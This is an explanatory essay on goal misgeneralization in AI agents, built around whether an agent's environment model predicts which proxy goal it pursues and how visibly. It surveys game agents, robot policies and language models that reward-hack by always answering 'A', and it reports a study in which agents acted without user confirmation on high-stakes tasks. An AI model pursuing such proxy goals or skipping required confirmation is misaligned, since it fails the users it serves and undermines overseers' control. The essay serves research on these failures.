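# Whether what an agent has learned about its environment predicts how its goals misgeneralize

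## Goals, environment models and the three predictions at issue

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent is any system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it, such as a program playing a video game or a robot in a corridor. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, a game-playing agent ran skilfully to the end of each level and generally ignored the coin it had been rewarded for reaching in training. The reward was correct, and nobody had programmed the agent to seek the end of the level instead.

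An agent that can cross a level full of enemies and obstacles has presumably learned a fair amount about how levels work. It is an open question whether an observer who examined that knowledge in advance could predict which wrong goal the agent will pursue, how competently it will pursue it, and how hard the failure will be to notice.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each moment the environment is in some state. The agent receives an observation of that state, often an incomplete one, and takes an action. The environment then passes into a new state, and a reward function returns a number. The policy is the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it over the whole history of observations and actions, because a single camera frame often leaves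 out something that matters. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, and the average runs over the situations that training happens to contain. Most of the trouble comes from that last condition.

Many of these agents have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. During training, the critic's estimates guide changes to the actor. The two parts can learn different wrong goals, as Langosco and colleagues found in one agent.

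In a hypothetical example, a company trains a robot to carry parcels along corridors. The reward is 1 when a parcel reaches the flat named on its label and 0 otherwise. The corridors vary in length, layout and clutter, so the robot learns to navigate well. In the training buildings, however, the flat on the label always happens to have the only blue door in the corridor. The company then moves the robot to a building with doors of every colour. The robot steers round a pushchair, waits for a resident to pass, and leaves the parcel in front of a blue door, although the label names the flat opposite, which has a green door.

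The change between the buildings is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met afterwards. The new situations are called out of distribution. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) distinguishes shifts that alter the environment from shifts that alter the objective. The robot's failure needs only a change in the environment, since the door has a different colour but the company still wants what it wanted before.

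### A wrong goal, a lost skill, a wrong reward

The intended goal, which the training reward was meant to make the agent pursue, is to deliver to the address on the label. Delivering to the blue door is a proxy goal because it earned about the same reward in training but requires different actions from the intended goal under distribution shift. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent whose training reward was correct competently pursues a proxy goal out of distribution.

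"Pursuit of a goal" needs some care when the pursuer is a neural network. Langosco and colleagues make it precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions that the agent produces. One explanation treats the system as an agent optimizing some reward function $R$, and averages over the candidates for $R$. The other treats it as a "device", a fixed policy that optimizes nothing in particular, and averages over devices:

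$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the weight that each candidate gets beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ still exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. They checked this in a small grid maze. A policy that walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be came out as an agent with probability 0.9999. A policy that had memorized one route, and moved at random once its starting point changed, came out at 0.07. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and it depends on which goals one thinks to include. For their video games they proposed a plausible goal and compared the behaviour with it.

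Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goals more loosely than Langosco and colleagues but failure more strictly. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, even if the network contains no representation of the goal. But in the new setting the agent must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would bring out the ability much faster than learning from scratch. Suppose the robot never learned to read labels, but still travels competently to blue doors and earns nothing. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization. Under the stricter definition the case is doubtful, and if a little tuning would not teach the robot to read labels, it is a failure of capability. Whether a case counts as goal misgeneralization can therefore depend on what information the agent has about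 its environment, which makes it harder to use that information to predict the failure.

A capability failure is easier to recognize because the agent does nothing effective out of distribution. The robot, for example, turns in circles by the lift. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work after the shift, since otherwise it tends to memorize action sequences that then fail. There must also be a proxy that correlates with reward in training but not after the shift. Neither condition guarantees that the agent learns the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn it more often when the proxy uses simpler features than the intended goal or supplies reward-like signals more frequently along the way.

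A badly specified reward is a different problem that can look similar. Suppose the company's sensor gives a reward whenever a parcel leaves the robot's tray, and the robot learns to throw parcels on the floor. We can distinguish the two problems by continuing to measure the reward after deployment. The throwing robot still scores well because it does what the sensor rewards, while the blue-door robot scores badly on the same reward that trained it. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the throwing robot received incorrect feedback, while the blue-door robot received correct feedback that left the goal underspecified, because at least two goals fitted all of it.

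The proxy need not match the true goal perfectly in training, either. If one training corridor in ten thousand had sent the parcel to a red door, a policy that always chose the blue one would have lost an average of only 0.0001 of reward per delivery, a very weak incentive to read labels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that when situations that separate the proxy from the true goal are rare enough, a policy with the wrong goal can be approximately optimal by the usual standard of expected reward.

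Lost skills and wrong goals are worth separating because they differ in how much damage they can do. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an agent that has lost its skills can only cause accidents through incompetence. In a small example measured by Shah and colleagues, an agent that followed a misleading partner accumulated large negative rewards, when standing still or acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. This argument is about how bad things can get, and it doesn't show that the average wrong goal is worse than the average breakdown. A lorry that loses its steering is dangerous, and an agent that runs past a coin hurts nobody. But a delivery robot that circles by the lift delivers nothing and is soon noticed, while one with the wrong goal can hand a few hundred parcels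 to strangers, which is harder to notice because each handover looks like a delivery.

### State, dynamics, plan and goal

An environment model is information inside the agent about the state of its surroundings and how actions change it. The more common name is "world model", a term that Zhu finds in use for anything from a video generator to an action policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take a narrow meaning that one can test. The environment has a transition function, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action taken:

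$$P_{ss'}(a)=P(S_{t+1}=s'\mid A_t=a,\ S_t=s).$$

A world model is any approximation $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ takes the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$, with error at most $\epsilon$, so that $|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)|\le\epsilon$. If pressing the lift button opens the doors 95% of the time and the robot's model gives a probability of 90%, the error on that transition is 0.05. By design, this definition excludes representations of the present state alone, which other researchers also call world models.

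The exclusion matters, because an agent might hold four different things:

- the present state: where the robot is, which doors are in view, what the label reads;
- the dynamics: what will happen if it presses the button or turns left;
- a plan: a sequence of actions under consideration or under way;
- a goal: whatever picks out some outcomes over others.

A few agents have separate components for modelling the environment and for scoring outcomes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes one called PlaNet. It estimates the present state from its observations and past actions, then generates many candidate action sequences of a fixed length. A learned transition model predicts the trajectory that each sequence would produce, and a learned reward model scores the predicted states. The agent then refines its candidates towards higher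 total scores. The state estimate, the transition model and the action sequence can all be inspected. The reward model is the nearest thing to a goal, although Ngo and colleagues would call it one only where it has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes.

PlaNet is an example of model-based reinforcement learning, in which developers train an explicit predictor of the environment and the agent uses it to choose actions. Model-free reinforcement learning trains the policy, or the estimates of future reward, directly from experience without such a predictor. A model-free agent may still have an implicit environment model, spread through the weights of a single network. Ngo and colleagues cite a simple car-racing task in which agents with only model-free training learned to predict the outcomes of actions as a by-product. The video-game agents of Langosco and colleagues are model-free,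 so any environment model they have is implicit, and researchers would have to extract it from the network's weights.

A network may also hold some of the four without the others. The robot could register that the lift is shut and press the button because doing so in that situation was rewarded in training, even though nothing in the network predicts what the button does. It could hold good information about dynamics but never plan a sequence of actions. Most important, it could register the exact address on the label while its actions depend only on the colour of the door. An observer who found the address inside the network would then be wrong to conclude that the robot was delivering to it.

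### Three predictions

Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities and goals in reinforcement learning roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and its reward function, respectively. If that is right, an agent's environment model should be useful for predicting its skill but may not be useful for predicting its goals. The question of whether the environment model predicts the failure is therefore too coarse and needs to be split into three.

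The question here is whether the environment model predicts which proxy goal the agent will pursue. The robot's training fitted "the blue door", but it might also have fitted "the door with the brightest paint". As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, the general account of goal misgeneralization establishes that the intended and unintended goals are both possible, but not which one training will produce. The environment model may narrow the possibilities. If the network holds no information about labels, its behaviour can't depend on them. A list of what the network does represent is therefore a list of candidate goals, though it doesn't show which one the agent will pursue. The agent's training history may be better evidence. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use it to try to predict behaviour out of distribution without looking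 inside the network.

One question is whether what an agent has learned about its environment predicts how competently it will pursue the proxy goal. Competence should be measured by success at the proxy goal in the new setting, for instance the share of trips on which the robot reaches a blue door. Reward on the intended goal would be the wrong measure, because it is low both for an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal and for one that is broken.

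Does what an agent has learned about its environment predict how hard its failure will be to notice? That difficulty depends on the observer as well as the agent. Someone who sees only that the robot moves smoothly and empties its tray will miss an error that a person checking labels catches at once. Even a highly competent robot's failure can be easy to notice, for example if it goes to the wrong door in front of the addressee.

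### The main hypothesis and its rival

The main hypothesis is that when an agent has a good environment model but a proxy goal, its failures are more competent and less visible. Ngo and colleagues argue for the claim about competence using agents like PlaNet. If such an agent's transition model improves while its reward model stays biased, it plans better towards the wrong goal. The claim about visibility needs a further assumption, either that skilled behaviour resembles success or that the agent's environment model includes the people watching it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises both concerns, warning that advancing capabilities could let AI systems pursue misaligned goals more effectively and produce outputs that systematically deceive their overseers.

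The rival hypothesis is that better knowledge of the environment lets the agent learn the intended goal in the first place. This has theoretical support. Richens and Everitt proved, for a simplified class of decision problems, that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, one that represents causes as well as correlations. A robot with such a model would have the information that the label determines where the reward comes from and that the paint merely accompanied it. Less formally, a system that knows a lot about parcels and addresses already has the concept it needs, so the intended goal should be easy to learn.

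The rival prediction faces two serious objections. Richens and Everitt themselves point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data fail to identify. If the blue door is in the same place in all of a thousand training corridors, the data cannot separate the effect of its colour from the effect of its location. Ngo and colleagues object to the informal version of the prediction. They argue that an optimization algorithm selects an AI system's goal, favouring whatever gives low training loss and suits the network's built-in biases, such as a bias towards simplicity. The system does not itself compare possible goals and choose the one its developers meant. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the rival prediction, because those same biases might favour the intended goal once the network already represents the relevant concept.

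The rival hypothesis cannot provide a guarantee. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, studied the training of agents to report their beliefs honestly. They proved that no training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The proof leaves open how likely such training is to produce one, and the rival hypothesis is a claim about likelihood.

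The two hypotheses could both be true. Let $m$ be the quality of the environment model, $p(m)$ the probability that training ends in a proxy goal, and $h(m)$ the average harm when it does. The expected harm from goal misgeneralization is then $p(m)\,h(m)$. Under the main hypothesis, $h$ rises as $m$ rises, and under the rival, $p$ falls. If both are true, a better model could raise or lower the expected harm. For example, if it cut the chance of a proxy goal from 0.5 to 0.2 and tripled the average harm, the expected harm would rise by a fifth.

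Those numbers are made up, and the real ones are hard to measure. A fair test has to improve the agent's environment model while leaving the link between blue doors and reward unchanged. Training in more varied environments is the obvious way to improve the model, but it also breaks the coincidences that let a proxy goal earn reward. If the robot then delivers to the right flat, the cause could be its better model or just the red doors it saw in training.

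## The documented cases of competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The original evidence for goal misgeneralization is a set of small experiments from 2022, most of them in simple games. Langosco and colleagues adapted theirs from Procgen, a suite of games in which a program generates the levels, so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. Their agents saw only pixels, had no memory of earlier frames, and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. In experiments like these, researchers can observe an agent's behavior directly, but they have to infer what it knows from what that behavior would require, which is often less knowledge than one would expect.

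### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random reachable spot, the agent generally ran past it. They describe the proxy goal as "move right". A further test, with an end wall that the agent could pass through, supported that description over "go to the wall".

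The same result has appeared in separate training runs and with different software. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the first write-up of the work, reports the same behavior in a CoinRun model that another team had trained and published. Shah and colleagues reproduced the failure with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's score hardly changed, which suggests that it had been collecting coins only by bumping into them. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would have, so they may have responded to it a little.

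Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably in the test. One commenter on the 2021 write-up read its graph as showing a threefold drop in the failure rate. Increasing the share of levels with a randomly placed coin helped further.

That result bears on the main question because the other 98% of the levels were unchanged. The agent presumably learned roughly as much about jumping and enemies either way, yet its goal changed. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the coins in the changed levels also gave the agent a reason to learn to recognize a coin wherever it appears, and that is knowledge about the environment too.

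A share of 2% does not work in every environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilt similar tasks as small grid worlds and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal require different actions. With ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted until that share reached about 10% in a maze with cheese in the corner and in a task with keys and chests. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

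### Cheese, gems and keys

In the first maze experiment of Langosco and colleagues, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put it somewhere random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Reaching the corner takes more than moving up and right, because the path through a maze often leads away from the corner for a while.

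They then widened the region in which training could place the cheese, from size 1 up to size 16. The mouse did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which they found somewhat surprising. This is possibly because a mouse that goes to the corner and looks around loses little reward when the cheese is always nearby. That can't be a complete explanation, because Shah and colleagues found that in CoinRun, scattering the coin over only the last 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to pursue it anywhere. The amount of variety needed to remove a proxy seems to depend on the task, but nobody has worked out how.

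In the second maze experiment, neither goal had a fixed location. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding trials in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). In the 2021 version, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem, so both agents favoured colour over shape. Whether choosing the gem in the second experiment counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines. The experiment is more useful as evidence of which proxy training favours when the reward does not distinguish between two.

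Their last game has keys and chests. The agent picks up keys by touching them. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. In training, where keys were scarce, collecting them was a good way to get chests open, and keys turned up more often than rewards did.

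The table lists what each agent needed to know to behave as it did. To "know" something here means only that the agent's actions depend on that information in some way.

| Case | What the agent must have known | What it need not have known |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | How to get past enemies, obstacles and gaps; which way is right | What a coin looks like; that coins pay; that the level has an end |
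| Cheese in the corner | Where the walls are; a route to the corner from wherever it starts | Where the cheese is, or that there is any |
| Line and gem | Routes through the maze; where something yellow is | The shape of the yellow thing |
| Keys and chests | Routes; what keys look like; that chests are worth a visit | That each chest uses up one key; that spare keys are worthless |

In every row, the fact that distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy is in the right-hand column. This is almost inevitable, because a proxy that earns nearly full reward gives the agent little incentive to learn that fact. But an agent may learn things it doesn't need. The gem-seeking agent would have behaved the same way whether it had no information about shape or registered shape but navigated by colour.

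The keys-and-chests agent also made a mistake that seems to reflect a gap in its knowledge. The game displays collected keys in the top right of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests remained unopened. A better model of the environment would presumably have corrected this mistake and made the agent more efficient at collecting keys, without giving it any reason to stop collecting them.

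### Testing whether a path has a goal

Langosco and colleagues tried out their formal test, which weighs the agent explanation of a trajectory against the device explanation, in a 20 by 20 grid. The candidate agents each want to reach one particular square, and all the accessible squares get equal weight beforehand. The candidate devices are fixed rules that see only what kind of cell lies directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal) and pick a move. Both are allowed to make random errors. The results, as negative logarithms, so that a smaller number means a better explanation, were:

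| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal at its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one memorized route and otherwise moves at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If agent and device start out equally likely, the last column follows from the other two:

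$$p(\text{agt}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=\log p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)-\log p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

For the misgeneralizing policy, $\Delta$ is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, which makes the agent explanation about eight million times better than the device explanation. For the memorized route, $\Delta$ is 69 − 72 = −3, which gives a probability of about 0.05. The published probability of 0.0674 corresponds to a $\Delta$ of about −2.6, and rounding in the two entries could explain the difference.

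The policy that walks to the wrong square and the one that reaches the right square both score 0.9999. The test therefore detects goal-directedness, but only the low reward shows that the goal is wrong. Researchers can also ask which goal best explains the path, but only after the policy has taken it and failed.

The validation also used easy cases. Langosco and colleagues scripted the four policies' trajectories instead of training the policies, and they wrote the misgeneralizing one to match what they had seen in the maze. Apart from the difficulty of choosing the candidate goals and computing the sums in larger environments, they acknowledge that a division into agents and devices doesn't naturally fit systems made of several agents. A high probability of being an agent also doesn't show what model of the environment a network has, because the calculation takes only the trajectory as input.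 A network that plans a route to the corner gets the same score as one that has a stored reaction for every square if they follow the same path.

### The agent that could see its reward falling

Shah and colleagues' best-known case involves an agent that another team built to study learning by imitation. The agent moves through a 3D world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot that knew the order was sometimes present and could disappear partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared. It received no direct reward for following the bot, although it was also trained to predict the bot's position.

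Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it skilfully and incurred repeated penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, an example of a capability failure in the same environment.

This case is unusual because the agent's past reward was one of its inputs. At every wrong sphere it had evidence that it was failing, but it kept following the bot. As Shah and colleagues say, realizing the mistake would in principle have been straightforward. The network may have discarded the reward input, or registered the penalties without using them to decide where to go next. It may also have counted the penalties against following the bot, but too lightly to matter. We can't tell from the behaviour which explanation is right. It seems most likely that the penalties played no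 part in the decision, because the partner in training was never wrong, so the agent had never been in a situation where a penalty meant that it should stop following.

That makes the case weaker evidence of stubbornness than it first appears, but it shows that an agent can have access to the information that would correct it without using it.

In another of their examples, an agent in a grid world earns reward for collecting apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training had rewarded apples and never shields, so its experience contained the information that distinguishes the two goals. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without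 monsters, didn't have this problem.

Shah and colleagues also found a case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of the cases in their paper to show the failure, so the collection is weak evidence of how common it is.

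### Robots that reach for the old place

Larger systems have since behaved similarly, but CoinRun had both a correct training reward and a proxy goal that takes skill to pursue, and each of the newer cases below lacks at least one of these.

The closest cases come from vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These models learn by imitating demonstrations, so their training has no reward that could be correct or incorrect. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization assumes reinforcement learning, but Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system.

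Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, showed that models scoring above 90% on a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks perform far worse when an object is moved. The arm goes to where the object used to be. If the experimenters replace the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picks up the soup, and if they remove the dressing, the arm still tries to grasp it. Zhou and colleagues call this rote memorization. Their explanation is a serious alternative to the view that the models are pursuing a wrong goal, because an arm that replays a stored movement is much more like a device than an agent.

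A policy can still complete the wrong task successfully. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object within reach. In simulation, four robot policies went for the scene's usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the requested one in at most 13%. Their completion rates for the unrequested task were about 70% to 95%. Two of the policies showed the same pattern on real robots. But because the scene was familiar, replaying a movement would also have succeeded, so these trials don't show that the policies remain skilled when their surroundings change.

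Two of Jiang and colleagues' findings bear on what the policies knew. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activations, could accurately recover which object the instruction had named. Two of the four policies were "world-action models", whose training includes predicting future video frames. They went for the old object in 98.3% and 96.3% of trials, compared with 86.5% and 96.5% for the policies without that training. Learning to predict the scene brought no visible benefit, but the four models differ in too many other ways to test this well.

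In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also intervened on the network. They tested six models after swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. Five closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. Its attention from the object's name also shifted to the object's new position.

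The instruction can influence the movements of $\pi_{0.5}$ through the image or directly from words to action. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn. Under a stricter count, the model made 29 successful reaches with neither route blocked. That number fell to 0 when they blocked the route through the image and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the model still made 199 successful reaches out of 200. So the model had located the object, and that information was already directing the arm towards it, but a learned association between the words and the old place usually overrode it.

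Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s task success on moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining. The stricter definition requires that the agent still be capable of the intended task, and this result shows that $\pi_{0.5}$ already had at least part of that capability.

### Language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment similar to CoinRun on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train the models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct. On shuffled questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided this failure, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama did not, so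 size alone doesn't explain which models fail.

Many of the models could still do the maths. One worked out that a juice box cost $2 more than another, which was the correct answer, option D, but then answered A. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a language-model judge found that the reasoning supported the right answer but the final choice was wrong in about 66% of test questions. The figure was 19% under a stricter check, which looked only for the correct number at the end of the reasoning.

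It is debatable whether this is competent pursuit of a goal. Always answering A takes no skill, and a fixed rule is about the simplest kind of device, so the test of Langosco and colleagues would give little reason to call the model an agent. The definition of Shah and colleagues fits better, because the model is capable of the intended task and its behavior is consistent with a different one. Here the model uses none of its intact knowledge to follow the proxy.

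*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a more artificial case, in which a model stops using an ability it still has. The researchers first taught a small language model two personas. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. They then applied reinforcement learning on A questions alone, which selected Alice. Accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the A and B questions differed only in their labels. The researchers had planted both behaviours and offer the result as an existence proof, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not whether ordinary training produces it.

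The case with the most capable systems falls outside the definition. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on frontier language models that write notes to themselves between sessions. During a harmless coding chore, a user asked the agent to prioritize speed. A judge model classified 77% to 99% of the resulting notes, depending on the agent, as standing goals, and only 32 of 575 tied the priority to the chore. With such notes loaded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the user's confirmation in 51% to 57% of high-stakes tasks that called for it, compared with less than 1% without memory.

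The agent did not learn this goal from a training reward. The case is still useful for studying prediction because the overbroad goal is written in plain English in a file that anyone can read before the agent acts. But Liang and colleagues rated how far similar notes about skipping confirmation went beyond what the user had said, and the ratings did not consistently predict how often the agents would act unsafely.

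## What competence proves about an agent's environment model, and why that model leaves the goal open

For each game in the documented cases, one can work out by hand what an agent had to know to play as it did. Richens and colleagues proved more generally that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions, regardless of its architecture or training. An observer could then infer the environment model from competence alone, without examining the network's internals. But the theorem doesn't cover most of the agents that have shown goal misgeneralization, and even an exact environment model is compatible with many different goals.

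### Questions that an agent answers by acting

The theorem is about goal-conditioned agents, which take a goal and the history so far as inputs. A goal is a list of conditions that the agent must meet in order, each either now, at the next step, or eventually. The length of the list is the goal's depth, $n$. For example, "Eventually reach the lift and press the button, then find the doors open at the next step" has depth 2. A goal can also join several lists with "or", and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them.

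An agent is competent if its failure rate, $\delta$, is low, meaning that for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible robot completes an errand 80% of the time, a robot with $\delta = 0.04$ must complete it at least 76.8% of the time. The environment must have fixed transition probabilities and finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another.

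The proof gives an agent either-or goals and infers probabilities from its choices. Suppose the lift doors open with probability 0.7 when the delivery robot presses the button, and an observer wants to find out whether that number can be recovered from the robot's behaviour. The observer gives the robot the goal of either turning left first and then getting at most $k$ openings in ten presses, or turning right first and then getting more than $k$. The robot's first move commits it to one option, so the observer only needs to see that move. When $k$ is 6, the left option succeeds 35% of the time and the right option 65%, so a perfect robot turns right. When $k$ is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it turns left. Richens and colleagues estimate the probability by taking the value of $k$ at which the agent switches, subtracting a half and dividing by the number of attempts. Here that gives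 6.5/10, or 0.65, which is 0.05 below the true value.

An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. With $\delta = 0.5$, it may choose any option that is at least half as likely to succeed as the other, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8 and the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. More presses make the estimate finer, at the price of deeper goals, since ten presses already need a depth of 21. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the observer recovers an estimate $\hat P$ of the whole transition function. Its error satisfies

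$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, a depth of 50 and a failure rate of 0.04, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/(49\times0.96)}$, or about 0.10. For a perfect agent, the bound equals the standard error the observer would get by pressing the button $(n-1)/2$ times and counting the outcomes. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster than the bound, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt n + 1/n$.

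Even a poor agent must have a good model if its goals are long enough. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one has $\delta = 0.9$, and the error bound for a probability of 0.5 still falls to 0.10 at a depth of 501. But the agent's model can miss rare events almost entirely. If the lift goes to the basement by mistake 1% of the time, the error bound at depth 50 and $\delta = 0.04$ is about 0.02, twice the probability of the mistake, so a robot could meet the theorem's conditions and behave as though the mistake never happened.

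Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They gave their agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. After 10,000 steps, the mean error was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 and 0.034 with goals up to depth 50. After 500 steps, the errors were 0.171 and 0.157. Deeper goals barely reduced the error in this case, presumably because the agents had learned poor models and the method could not recover better models than the agents had.

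At every level of experience, the agents failed completely on some goals. This violates the theorem's condition, which must hold for every goal and not just on average, so the method seems to work even when that condition isn't met. But these agents were model-based, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover a model that is known to exist. The claim that an equally competent model-free agent must also have a model depends on the proof.

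### What the theorem leaves out

The proof needs about $n$ either-or goals for each transition, which is a lot, though far fewer than the theorem's statement suggests. A CoinRun agent has learned to pursue one goal and takes no goal as an input, so an observer can't give it even one either-or goal. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think the agent has a detailed model of how jumping works, though it may have one.

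An agent can be skilled at one goal while knowing very little about its environment. In an empty corridor, an agent that always moves right will reach the right-hand end from anywhere, and it needs no information about what its actions do or where it is. CoinRun levels contain gaps and enemies, so a successful agent must at least respond to them. How much it must predict rather than react to depends on the game.

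Richens and colleagues also proved that agents with only immediate goals don't need a model either. A robot trying to open a lift at the next step by pressing one of two buttons only needs to know which button is more likely to work. It would press the same button whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%, so we can't tell from its choice which pair is correct. The blog post *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which controls a room's temperature by comparing it with a set point, without predicting anything.

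The theorem also shows only that the policy contains enough information for an observer to calculate the transition probabilities. The agent itself may never calculate them or plan with them. A huge table that listed the right first move for every goal would meet the theorem's condition. Failing the condition doesn't prove that an agent lacks a good model either, since an agent that has an excellent model but plans badly will fail too many goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge both points.

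Goal misgeneralization creates a further problem, because the method treats each choice as a judgement about probabilities, which makes sense only if the agent is pursuing the goal that the observer set. Suppose the robot turns right every time because there is a blue door on the right. It then picks "more than $k$ openings" for every $k$, and the procedure returns an estimate close to 1. The observer would conclude that the robot has a false belief about lifts, when it actually has the wrong goal. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the robot's failure rate on the goals the observer set would be high, but an observer who assumed the robot was competent would extract a false model.

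### Random policies, hidden states and untested distinctions

The original theorem assumes that the agent chooses without randomness and sees the whole state, but few modern agents do either. Several 2026 papers relax these assumptions.

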